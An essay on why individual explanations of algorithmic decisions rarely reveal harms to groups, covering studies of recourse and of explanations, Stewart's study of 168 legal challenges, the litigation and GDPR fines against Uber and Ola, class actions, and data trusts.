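The last answer in the table also works as advice, because the day driver could switch to nights. If all 800 day drivers switched, 1,000 drivers would compete for the night's passengers and most of them would not get 50 trips. The explanation was true for her only while the other day drivers kept working days.

Lending can have the same problem. Suppose another lender has enough money for 100 loans and gives them to the 100 applicants with the most savings. There are 1,000 applicants, each with a different amount. The successful ones have between £10,000 and £10,099, and the other 900 have between £9,100 and £9,999. The lender tells each of the 900 that she would have got a loan if she had saved £1,000 more. This is true of each of them, since even the poorest would have had £10,100.

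A year later the same 1,000 people apply for another 100 loans. The 900 who were refused the first time have all followed the advice and now have between £10,100 and £10,999. The threshold has risen from £10,000 to £10,900, and the lender again refuses 900 people. These are 800 of those who followed the advice and the 100 who got loans the first time.

If only 100 people had taken the advice, all of them would have got loans in place of the original 100. With 300 it would have worked for one in three, and with 900 it works for one in nine. The savers still have their savings and may be safer borrowers as a result, but someone who gave up a holiday to get a loan and was refused has reason to feel misled. The advice fails because the lender makes only 100 loans, which the explanation left out. A lender with a fixed threshold and enough money could have approved everyone who reached £10,000.

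Recourse is a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing something about herself, and most researchers have studied it one person at a time. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) instead simulated what happens when many people act on counterfactuals and the company retrains its model on the new data. Both the population and the model shifted, in some situations by enough to undermine the advice. They describe this as a hidden external cost, much like the one a person imposes on others by selling data. One of their remedies is to advise people to go further past the threshold than they need to. That can help when a retrained model has moved slightly, but if people are competing for 100 loans, it would only push the threshold higher.

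*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates applicants who reapply over time, competing with one another and with newcomers. The advice they had received stayed reliable only under a small set of conditions. Both studies are simulations, so they cannot measure how many real applicants follow this kind of advice. A lender could avoid much of the problem by telling each applicant her rank and the number of loans available.

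### Whether people notice unfairness

People might still use explanations to spot unfair treatment, though experiments suggest that their success depends on how visible the unfairness is. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested people who made decisions with the help of a biased model. Explanations helped them recognise bias when the model used a protected trait directly, but not when it used another trait correlated with the protected one. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions.

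Participants were better at recognising indirect bias when the researchers disclosed it to them. The disclosure gave them a fact about many people that nobody could have worked out from the explanation of a single case.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested different styles of explanation by asking more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some styles were better at exposing problems with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Some also made people more confident that the system was fair. A company that can choose the style may therefore influence which problems people see.

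If the platform chose the day rate because most day drivers have children at home, the hour of a trip is a proxy for parenthood, even though it looks like an innocent reason for a difference in pay. A driver would need figures on everyone who works the day shift to find that out.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

If explanations reveal so little, people who win cases against algorithms must be relying on something else. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged an algorithm's part in a decision, in fields such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart counted a case as successful if it ended in a judgment, order or regulator's finding in the challenger's favour, or in a settlement of at least $50,000. The study mainly compares cases in which challengers obtained evidence about the system with cases in which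 they did not.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With evidence | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| Without evidence | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The one success achieved without evidence came through political pressure. California had locked large numbers of people out of their unemployment benefits, and it reversed this after a public outcry.

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with evidence, 94 per cent succeeded after a detailed explanation and 94 per cent after none. All four people who had detailed explanations but no evidence lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they fit Stewart's argument that understanding a decision is different from being able to show that it was wrong.

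Stewart identifies five ways in which a challenge can fail, and a day driver could run into any of them.

| Failure | What happens to the day driver |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The platform gives her no reason for her pay |
| Explanation without evidence | It gives her a reason that she cannot check |
| Evidence without a forum | She has proof, but nobody has a duty to hear her complaint |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her and can decide however he likes |
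| Standards without remedies | The reviewer agrees with her, but the platform changes nothing |

Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also deals mainly with opacity, although a court that receives the company's confidential information can at least check whether an explanation is true.

Evidence alone does not explain the gap between 93 and 9 per cent. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people drop claims when the evidence goes against them, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges all this and does not claim that evidence caused the successes. Some of the gap also comes from how access to evidence was defined. In borderline cases, people who could make a specific, testable claim counted as having partial access, while people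 whose claims stayed general counted as having none, and specific claims are easier to win.

Stewart coded every case, and no one else checked the work. Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same answer about evidence in 47. The totals also vary slightly between tables, one of which lists 121 resolved cases instead of 120 and 12 failures without evidence instead of 10. The text describes a dispute over pay estimates on LinkedIn as a failure despite evidence, but the case list records it as a failure without evidence. These discrepancies matter because the group without evidence has only 11 resolved cases. It also has 17 open cases, and if all of them succeeded, its success rate would rise from 9 to 64 per cent.

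Evidence was also useless where the law gave people no claim. Stewart counts six cases against online platforms in which people had full evidence and lost because of Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The count is questionable, since the US Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds and before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The general point still applies to the day drivers, who could prove their full loss and find that no law forbids paying drivers more at night.

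### Testing the system with altered inputs

Stewart proposes a new right, "counterfactual interrogation", under which people would test a system themselves instead of relying on the counterfactual that the company selects. A test like this has already worked in practice. According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The company settled the case for $365,000 in 2023. Her test exposed the age rule, and the commission used records of other applicants to show that the company had applied it systematically.

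Under the proposal, anyone who received an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system, and could then test up to 50 altered versions of her own data. The company would have to use the version that made the decision. She would see the resulting scores and rankings but not the model's workings. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71.

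An applicant could appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant reversed the decision, moved her ranking by more than 15 percentage points, or formed a consistent pattern with at least two other such changes. A smaller shift in ranking would be enough for applicants close to the threshold. The employer would then have to justify the difference. People will disagree about whether some changes ought to be irrelevant, such as replacing "25 years" of experience with "extensive" experience. Stewart would leave that to whoever hears the appeal.

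A company could cheat by recognising the tests and behaving better during them, as carmakers did in emissions tests. To prevent this, Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests. The limit of 50 is meant to stop people from working out how to beat the system.

With this right, the day driver could use a single test to see that one of her trips would have paid £10.40 at night instead of £9.90. But fares vary so much from trip to trip that a 5 per cent difference might not move her ranking far enough for an appeal. She also wouldn't learn that day pay had fallen, because she would need to run the same trip through the old formula, and the proposal only gives her access to the version that set her pay.

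Drivers who worked together could learn more, but Stewart's safeguards would hinder them. The system would flag 100 people who submitted the same series of tests, which is what an organised group of drivers would do. Yet the proposal also encourages people to share their results to reveal patterns. Stewart does not resolve this tension, and states that the right is meant for individual disputes and does not address systemic harm.

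### The case against a right to explanation, and for it

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the best-known case against relying on explanations in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that the GDPR was unclear about when anyone could demand an explanation, and that the kinds computer scientists knew how to produce might not be what the law required. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people who receive information can act on it. Most people lack the time and expertise to do so. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks in advance or having it certified.

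The CJEU has since ruled that the right exists, which answers part of the first objection. It also requires explanations to be in plain language, but requesting a clear explanation and acting on it still takes time, and the day driver stands to gain £5 a week. Edwards and Veale were more hopeful about explanations that let people explore a system interactively, and Stewart's proposal is similar.

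Explanations are most useful when a company has its facts wrong. If Dun & Bradstreet had attributed somebody else's debts to CK, she would have recognised the mistake immediately from an explanation, without expertise or help from other borrowers. A statistician with the scores of every borrower in Austria could easily have missed it.

An explanation can also expose an unlawful rule. The expert in CK's case thought her sex might have been one of the facts used in her score. If Dun & Bradstreet had told her that being a woman lowered it, that one explanation would have revealed a harm to every woman the company scored in the same way. But few companies will volunteer such a reason, and many systems instead use traits correlated with sex. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment failed to recognise the use of correlated traits as bias.

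The most promising way for the day drivers to use explanations is to compare them. Weekly earnings vary so much that detecting the £5 loss took the pay records of 44 drivers, whereas an exact explanation contains no random variation. Suppose one day driver and one night driver each get an explanation before and after the new formula takes effect, and each explanation states the multiplier. The day driver's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.99 and the night driver's rises from 1 to 1.04. Those four explanations would show the whole change in rates, though not how many drivers work each shift.

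But the platform would have to state the multiplier, and the CJEU accepts much less precise explanations. The two drivers would also have to find each other and to have asked before anything changed. If a system prices every trip separately using dozens of factors, there is no single multiplier to state, and the drivers would again need a large sample.

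## How platform workers have contested algorithms in court and before regulators

Uber drivers began taking their requests for data to court in July 2020, when four British drivers asked a court in Amsterdam to make the company hand over their personal data and explain how its algorithms worked (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), alleged that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with electronic tags for lateness, cancelled trips and attitude. The union also wanted these profiles because records of drivers' performance would suggest that Uber managed them. Uber had denied this in employment cases around the world, where it argued that drivers were self-employed.

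The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. In Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers' data rights*, their lawyer, Anton Ekker, recalls that James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange called to ask whether he could make a simple access request for British drivers. In Ekker's view, the cases were still only access requests, and they had become huge because Uber hired one of the biggest Dutch law firms and fought every point.

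### Closed accounts and symbolic reviews

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in three cases. Two concerned data and explanations, one against Uber and the other against Ola. In the third, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud wanted to know how it had reached those decisions.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain that the court ordered Ola to reveal the logic behind a fully automated decision to deduct money from drivers' earnings, which no Dutch court had done before. Uber did better because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, and the court accepted Uber's claim that its fraud department reviewed every recommendation from the software.

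Opinions differed on who had won. The ADCU union's announcement, *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, emphasised that the judges had rejected Uber's argument that drivers abused the right of access by coordinating their requests. But *All initiatives*, a register from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, says the same judgments did not require either company to provide further information.

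The drivers won a fourth case outright. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that on 14 April 2021 the court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week because it regarded their dismissals as automated decisions. This seems to be the case that Ekker describes as a dispute over facial recognition checks. Uber did not appear, so the drivers won by default, and he puts their compensation at about €100,000 in total. The judgment is weak evidence of what the law requires, since nobody had argued Uber's side.

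The drivers appealed in the other three cases, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted their requests for information (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023). In the case about closed accounts, Uber had told each of four drivers that its decision was final, and three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). The court examined what Uber's reviewers did and concluded that their reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). After this ruling, a company could no longer escape Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

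Uber had also relied on trade secrets, but the court held that a company cannot use them to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. The CJEU was more cautious two years later in the case of CK and her phone contract, and left such questions for an authority or a court to decide.

The two data cases covered more than dismissals. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber's drivers had asked about "batched matching" (its method of assigning trips), upfront pricing and average ratings, and Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* says the court recognised a right to information about the logic of automated systems for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing. The court had not decided whether the prices themselves were lawful.

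WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that on 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not given two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the explanation required by the appeal ruling. The penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days, and was still growing. The judge called the failure serious. The union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* adds that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

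This money was for the drivers, but the order did nothing directly for anyone else whose account Uber had closed. Before the appeal, Brave New Europe's interviewer had asked Ekker how drivers could change Uber's overall operations if it carried on as before after each defeat. He replied that court victories would make it easier for the data protection authority to act, and easier to demand transparency in a later class action. The authority was by then investigating Uber because of a complaint from France.

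### One French complaint and three fines

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. PersonalData.IO, the Geneva association that worked with Brahim Ben Ali, had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automated decisions to disconnect them.

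Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. The CNIL therefore passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, which opened an investigation in April 2021, as Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* reports. The complaint led to three fines.

| Date of decision | Fine | What the Dutch authority found |
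|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Uber did not properly tell drivers how long it kept their data or where it sent the data |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without enough protection |
| 17 August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Uber deactivated accounts by fully automated decisions and did not inform drivers properly |

The smallest fine also concerned the right of access. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that Uber's app had a form for requesting data but that drivers had trouble finding and reading it. The authority acknowledged that Uber had since taken steps to fix the problems.

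The second fine concerned data transfers to the United States and had little to do with algorithms. Companies that send personal data there need a legal mechanism to protect it, such as standard contract terms. Uber stopped using those terms in August 2021 and did not adopt a new mechanism until late 2023, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*. The gap affected every European driver, and none could have detected it from their own pay or ratings.

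The largest fine was against Uber, for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL, no human took part in these decisions. Uber has since stopped the practice.

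Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also said that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, whereas the Dutch authority's findings cover both kinds of deactivation over several years. The authority has not published its own total.

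The amount of Uber's €825 million fine depends on the company's size as well as its conduct. GDPR fines of this kind can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is roughly 1.85 per cent of that. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but Paul-Olivier Dehaye of PersonalData.IO has said the association is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

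Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision. Uber is also still contesting the two earlier fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

Even so, the French drivers, unlike those in the Amsterdam cases, did not have to work out how Uber's system operated or prove how much money they had lost, because the authority could investigate the company itself. Its finding also concerned Uber's general practice, not just the accounts of the people who complained. However, the fine for automated decisions came six years after the complaint.

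A driver who loses her account finds out as soon as she tries to work, without needing anyone else's records, and a court can order Uber to reverse the decision. The deactivations may also involve a population-level harm. If passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, for example, a rule based on ratings would remove those drivers more often. The finding that no human took part in the decisions doesn't show whether this happened. A human reviewer who saw only one driver's low ratings might not notice the pattern either.

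### The claim over dynamic pay

Pay is harder to contest because a driver may not know she has lost anything. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a formal warning before legal action, demanding that it stop using its dynamic pay system. Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model* reports that Worker Info Exchange wanted a return to transparent pay-setting with human oversight.

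The campaign relied on the audit by Binns and colleagues. The European Trade Union Confederation's invitation to its members, *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), states that 82 per cent of longer-serving British drivers earned less under dynamic pay, which matches the audit's figure of 93 out of 114 drivers. The invitation also states that Uber's commission often exceeds 50 per cent of the fare. The audit found commissions that high on some trips, but Uber's median share was 29 per cent.

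In September 2026 the dispute became a collective action for about 240,000 drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that Worker Info Exchange International, an Amsterdam foundation, filed it at the city's district court for drivers in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. The foundation wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

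Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* sets out the foundation's four main complaints, which the earlier cases support to very different degrees.

| What the foundation alleges | What the earlier cases established |
|---|---|
| Dynamic pay relies on unlawful automated decisions | Drivers have a right to learn the logic of dynamic pricing |
| Uber is not open about how the pay system works | Uber gave drivers too little information about automated deactivations, a finding now under appeal |
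| Uber unlawfully used drivers' past data to train its algorithm | Nothing on this point |
| Uber unlawfully sent drivers' data to the United States | The Dutch authority found this in 2024, and Uber is contesting it |

The Article 22 complaint is the most ambitious of these. To succeed, the foundation has to show that there was a decision, that it was fully automated, and that it significantly affected the driver. Full automation may be the easiest of the three to show, because Uber sets millions of fares in real time and could hardly have a person check each one.

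The third point depends on what counts as the decision. At 50 trips a week, a loss of £5,300 a year is about £2 a trip. Uber could argue that no single fare affects a driver significantly, and that Article 22 does not cover a series of small decisions. The foundation answers this by treating the pay and work allocation systems themselves as automated decisions. The CJEU has interpreted "decision" broadly before, when it held that a Schufa score could be one, but a score is about one person. Extending the term to a whole pay system would be a larger step, and a court that took it would come close to recognising population-level harm under a right written for individuals.

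Even if Article 22 applies, Uber may rely on the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. It would have to explain why it could not use fixed rates for time and distance, as it did for years. If the exception applied, drivers would still have the right to human review.

British drivers may benefit from suing in Amsterdam. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, but the EU's GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's activities at its European offices, wherever the people concerned live. The foundation says Uber's Dutch company is jointly responsible for drivers' data in Britain and the European Economic Area. If the court agrees, British drivers could rely on the stricter EU rules. CJEU rulings would also bind the Dutch judges, but not judges in London.

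### How much drivers lost, and compared with what

The foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the losses from driver data in Britain and the Netherlands.

| | Alleged loss of income per year | Alleged fall in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Affected drivers in Britain, since 2021 | £5,300 | £3.44 |
| Affected drivers in the Netherlands, since 2022 | €7,500 | €7.15 |

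These averages come from one side's expert, and no court has tested them. The hourly and yearly figures are plausibly consistent with each other. If the yearly loss came entirely from lower hourly pay, British drivers would be working about 30 hours a week and Dutch drivers about 20. The hourly figure for Britain is also close to the fall of £3.14 that Binns and colleagues found. But the two estimates may not be independent, because Worker Info Exchange helped collect the data for the audit and may have supplied some of the same records to Oxera.

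If "affected" drivers are only those who lost money, an estimate that covers only them cannot show whether a system reduced drivers' total pay or shifted pay from some drivers to others, as the imaginary platform's formula did. The Uber audit does suggest that pay fell overall, although hourly pay rose for 21 of the 114 drivers it followed. Some of those 21 would probably earn less if the court ordered Uber to restore fixed rates.

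Compensation under the GDPR also requires a causal link. The foundation has to show that drivers lost money because Uber broke the law, by comparing their actual pay with what they would have earned if it had complied. Suppose a court held that the imaginary platform had broken Article 22. If the platform would otherwise have kept its old formula, each day driver lost £260. But the platform could argue that it would have used the same new formula after a manager had properly reviewed it, in which case the drivers lost no money because of the breach.

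Uber could make a similar argument, which is probably the most serious obstacle to the claim for lost pay. The foundation can reply that nobody could meaningfully review millions of separate fares, so Uber could realistically comply only by going back to a published rate. This reply would be more convincing if the court also found that Uber had unlawfully used drivers' data to build the system, since human review could not cure that breach.

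Article 22 suits disputes over dismissals better than disputes over pay, mainly because a dismissal may rest on a mistake that a reviewer can find. A person who reviews a suspected fraud might learn that the driver took a detour because the road had closed, and give her account back. A reviewer who looked at a day driver's pay would find that the platform had applied its formula correctly, and the driver would still be £5 short. Article 22 limits how companies make decisions, but it doesn't set a fair rate of pay or determine how companies should divide money between groups of workers.

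### How one case can represent many people

Article 80 of the GDPR let the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complain on behalf of the French drivers. Under this article, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for them and, if national law allows, to claim compensation. EU countries may also let such organisations complain or sue without authorisation, which would help an ad hoc group whose members don't know they belong to it. But the GDPR's preamble says that an organisation may not be allowed to claim compensation for people who have not authorised it.

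Since 2020, a Dutch act known as the WAMCA has allowed an organisation to seek damages for a whole class of people in one case. In exchange, organisations must meet stricter conditions before a court will hear them, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Almost 5 years of class actions under the WAMCA*. They must show, among other things, that they represent the class adequately, have sound governance and can pay for the case. The court can also reject a case that has too little connection with the Netherlands.

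People who live in the Netherlands are normally part of such a case unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. A driver in the Netherlands who has never heard of the Uber claim could receive compensation, but one in Britain would usually have to sign up. The opt-out rule is much better at compensating people for small losses, but it is also more vulnerable to challenge, because Uber could argue that the GDPR does not permit compensation claims on behalf of drivers who never authorised the foundation.

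Through its website, the foundation is inviting people to join the case if they have driven for Uber since November 2020 in Britain or anywhere in the European Economic Area, a wider area than the seven countries in the announcement. Drivers pay nothing if the case fails. An investor, Innsworth Capital, is funding the case and can receive a success fee of up to 25 per cent of each driver's compensation, or 22.5 per cent for union members. The foundation will ask the court to make Uber pay the fee. If the court refuses, a driver who won £5,300 could lose up to £1,325 of it to the fee, plus a share of the costs.

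The case is still at its first stage. After an organisation files a claim, others normally have three months to file competing claims over the same events, and the court then chooses an exclusive representative. The court must also decide whether the claim is admissible before it considers whether dynamic pay is lawful, so a ruling on drivers' pay is unlikely soon.

In a Dutch case, a foundation sued several Facebook companies for misusing people's data. According to slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the court would not hold the American parent or the Dutch subsidiary jointly responsible because the foundation had not said clearly enough which uses of data it meant, or how those companies had determined them. Worker Info Exchange International will need to be more specific than the foundation was about which Uber company decides what, and Uber holds most of those details.

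### Where differences between people defeat a claim

The best-known British attempt failed because the people it represented differed too much. In *Lloyd v Google*, Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent in 2011 and 2012. He used an old procedure that lets one person represent everyone with "the same interest" in a claim. Asking each user what had happened would have cost far too much, so he sought the same sum for each of them for the loss of control over their data. His side suggested £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

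The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. It held that the law in force at the time compensated people for financial loss or distress, not for a breach alone. Lloyd would have had to show what Google did with each person's data and what harm followed, but browser use varied widely from person to person. The court said he could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could have claimed damages. Few investors would fund that first stage, because it produces no money.

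The judgment concerned an older data protection act, so it does not settle every claim under the current law. But it helps explain why Amsterdam attracted claimants, especially as Britain does not let organisations bring data protection claims without authorisation from the people affected.

By this standard, the imaginary platform's drivers would have a comparatively easy case. The new formula cut every daytime fare by 1 per cent, so the platform could calculate each driver's loss from her records in seconds. Dynamic pricing makes the calculation much harder because, if Uber sets each fare separately, it requires an estimate of what every trip would otherwise have paid. Proving a shared loss therefore becomes harder as a company tailors its prices more closely to individuals.

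Differences between drivers also eventually defeated a claim that could have improved their pay without reference to data. The Dutch trade union FNV argued that Uber drivers were employees, so the taxi industry's collective agreement applied to them. The agreement's pay requirements would have applied whatever formula Uber used. The Amsterdam District Court agreed with FNV in 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status* explains that the court regarded management by algorithm as a "modern relationship of authority", because Uber decided fares and used ratings to discipline drivers.

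On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to classify all Uber drivers as employees. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that some drivers had sided with Uber and said they ran their own businesses. The Dutch Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that a driver's own entrepreneurship counts in deciding her status, so two people who do the same work through the same app can have different rights. An individual driver can still argue that she is an employee. But a union can no longer use that one case to settle every driver's status, and drivers who want to be covered by the collective agreement may have to prove their circumstances separately.

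The pay claim avoids this problem in part, because the GDPR protects both employees and the self-employed. The question of whether Uber's pay system complies with Article 22 is also largely the same for every driver. A court could therefore rule on the system once and decide later how much each driver is owed, much as the UK Supreme Court suggested. If the drivers won that first ruling, they would know that Uber had broken the law but not what they were owed.

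### When the law compares groups

In the United States, a case about hiring software shows how a claim differs when the law itself addresses effects on groups. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, he argues that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

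Mobley's own rejections prove little. If similar applicants succeed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about 0.6 per cent, which would be suspicious. At a 1 per cent success rate, the chance is about 37 per cent, and he may just have been unlucky. He needs to know how other applicants fared, and American discrimination law makes that evidence relevant. Its doctrine of "disparate impact" covers neutral-looking rules that disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody intended them to.

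In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its tools had not recommended. Workday argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and in the jobs and employers they had applied to. The judge answered that they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage.

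That order did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and Workday could ask the court to break up the group after both sides exchanged evidence. People also have to opt in, as British drivers do in Amsterdam, which is hard to organize when Workday has told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. The law is uncertain too, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act.

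If the case gets far enough, though, the claimants can use court procedure to demand records about the whole group. Workday's tools have handled so many applications that the sample would be large enough. If older applicants do worse, the defence then has to justify the practice on grounds other than age. Each step concerns the group, whereas a court applying Article 22 starts with a decision about one person.

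European discrimination law can work in a similar way. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo over a system that let higher-ranked riders book the best shifts first. A rider who missed a booked shift dropped in the ranking whatever the reason, even if it was a strike. The court found that this discriminated against riders who went on strike. The claimants were trade unions, which Italian law allows to sue over collective discrimination even when they cannot identify the victims. They did not have to prove that any particular rider had lost a shift, and the court awarded them €50,000.

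Day drivers on the hypothetical platform could use their group's losses as evidence in the same way, but only if they could link their shift to age, sex, union activity or another protected ground.

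## Data trusts and what their pilots tested

Most people who suffer the same loss have no organisation like Worker Info Exchange to collect their records, and no foundation to sue for them. A data trust could provide something similar before a loss occurs. Its trustees manage data, or rights over data, under a legal duty to the people it serves, so they could in principle compare those people's records as soon as a company changed its system. Organisations in Britain and Jersey have run pilots, but nearly all aimed to share data more widely rather than to detect or challenge harm.

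### Trustees, beneficiaries and loyalty

The trust is an old device of English law. Crusaders sometimes transferred their land to someone else before they left, and the ordinary courts could not help them if the new owner refused to give it back. From the fourteenth century, a separate court of equity could help in such cases. In a modern trust, a settlor transfers something valuable to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries.

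*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) applies the legal trust to personal data. In this version, the settlors and beneficiaries are usually the same people, and they place their legal rights in the trust, while the records themselves could stay where they are. Drivers who joined such a trust would give the trustees power to request their records, have them moved or erased, and negotiate how a platform may use them.

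Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than an ordinary duty of care to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A trustee has to be loyal to the beneficiaries alone. He can be paid for his work, but he may not otherwise profit from the trust or let his own interests conflict with theirs. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee must show that he acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject a proposal by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin to make data companies themselves into fiduciaries. A company also has to serve its shareholders, which puts it in the position of a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

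They want many trusts with different terms. One might favour medical research, another might seek the highest price for its members' data, and a third might keep risks as low as possible. People could switch between them. The closest precedent they offer is the land societies of the nineteenth century, which helped people without much money acquire the freehold land they needed to vote.

A trust could also strengthen agreements not to sell data. In the economic example with two people, a platform could break such an agreement by paying one of them slightly more than she valued her privacy. It could not do this if only the trustees could sell. But a member who is free to leave can still take the platform's offer, and the platform can learn much the same information from people who never joined. Delacroix and Lawrence offer a partial answer for genetic data, where a parent could set up a trust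 for the benefit of children and other relatives.

### Two shifts in one trust

A trust would not have to be large to detect harm. On the imaginary platform, it takes the records of 44 day drivers to show their loss of £5 a week. The night drivers' gain is four times as big, so the records of three of them would be enough to show it. A trust with 47 typical members could therefore find that the new formula had cut day drivers' pay and raised night drivers' pay.

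Its trustees would owe loyalty to all 47 members and have to treat them impartially, but a successful challenge to the formula would cost each night driver £20 a week. The trustees could publish the figures without taking sides, particularly if the terms of the trust required it. Campaigning for the day drivers seems much harder to reconcile with those duties.

A trust for day drivers alone would avoid the conflict, but it would not have the night drivers' records. Without them, it could show that its members had lost money, but not whether the cause was a change in the formula or a fall in demand. Delacroix and Lawrence expect trusts to share data with one another where their terms allow it. But trustees owe loyalty to their own members, so those of a night drivers' trust would have a duty to refuse if sharing was likely to cost their members money.

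### What can legally go into a trust

Lawyers usually describe a trust as a way of holding property, and data is unusual property because anyone can copy it without removing the original. A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that data could not form the basis of a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights rather than things. For example, a solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account has only a right to be paid by the bank, and he can hold that right on trust for the clients. By the same reasoning, people could place their data rights in a trust even if nobody owns the data.

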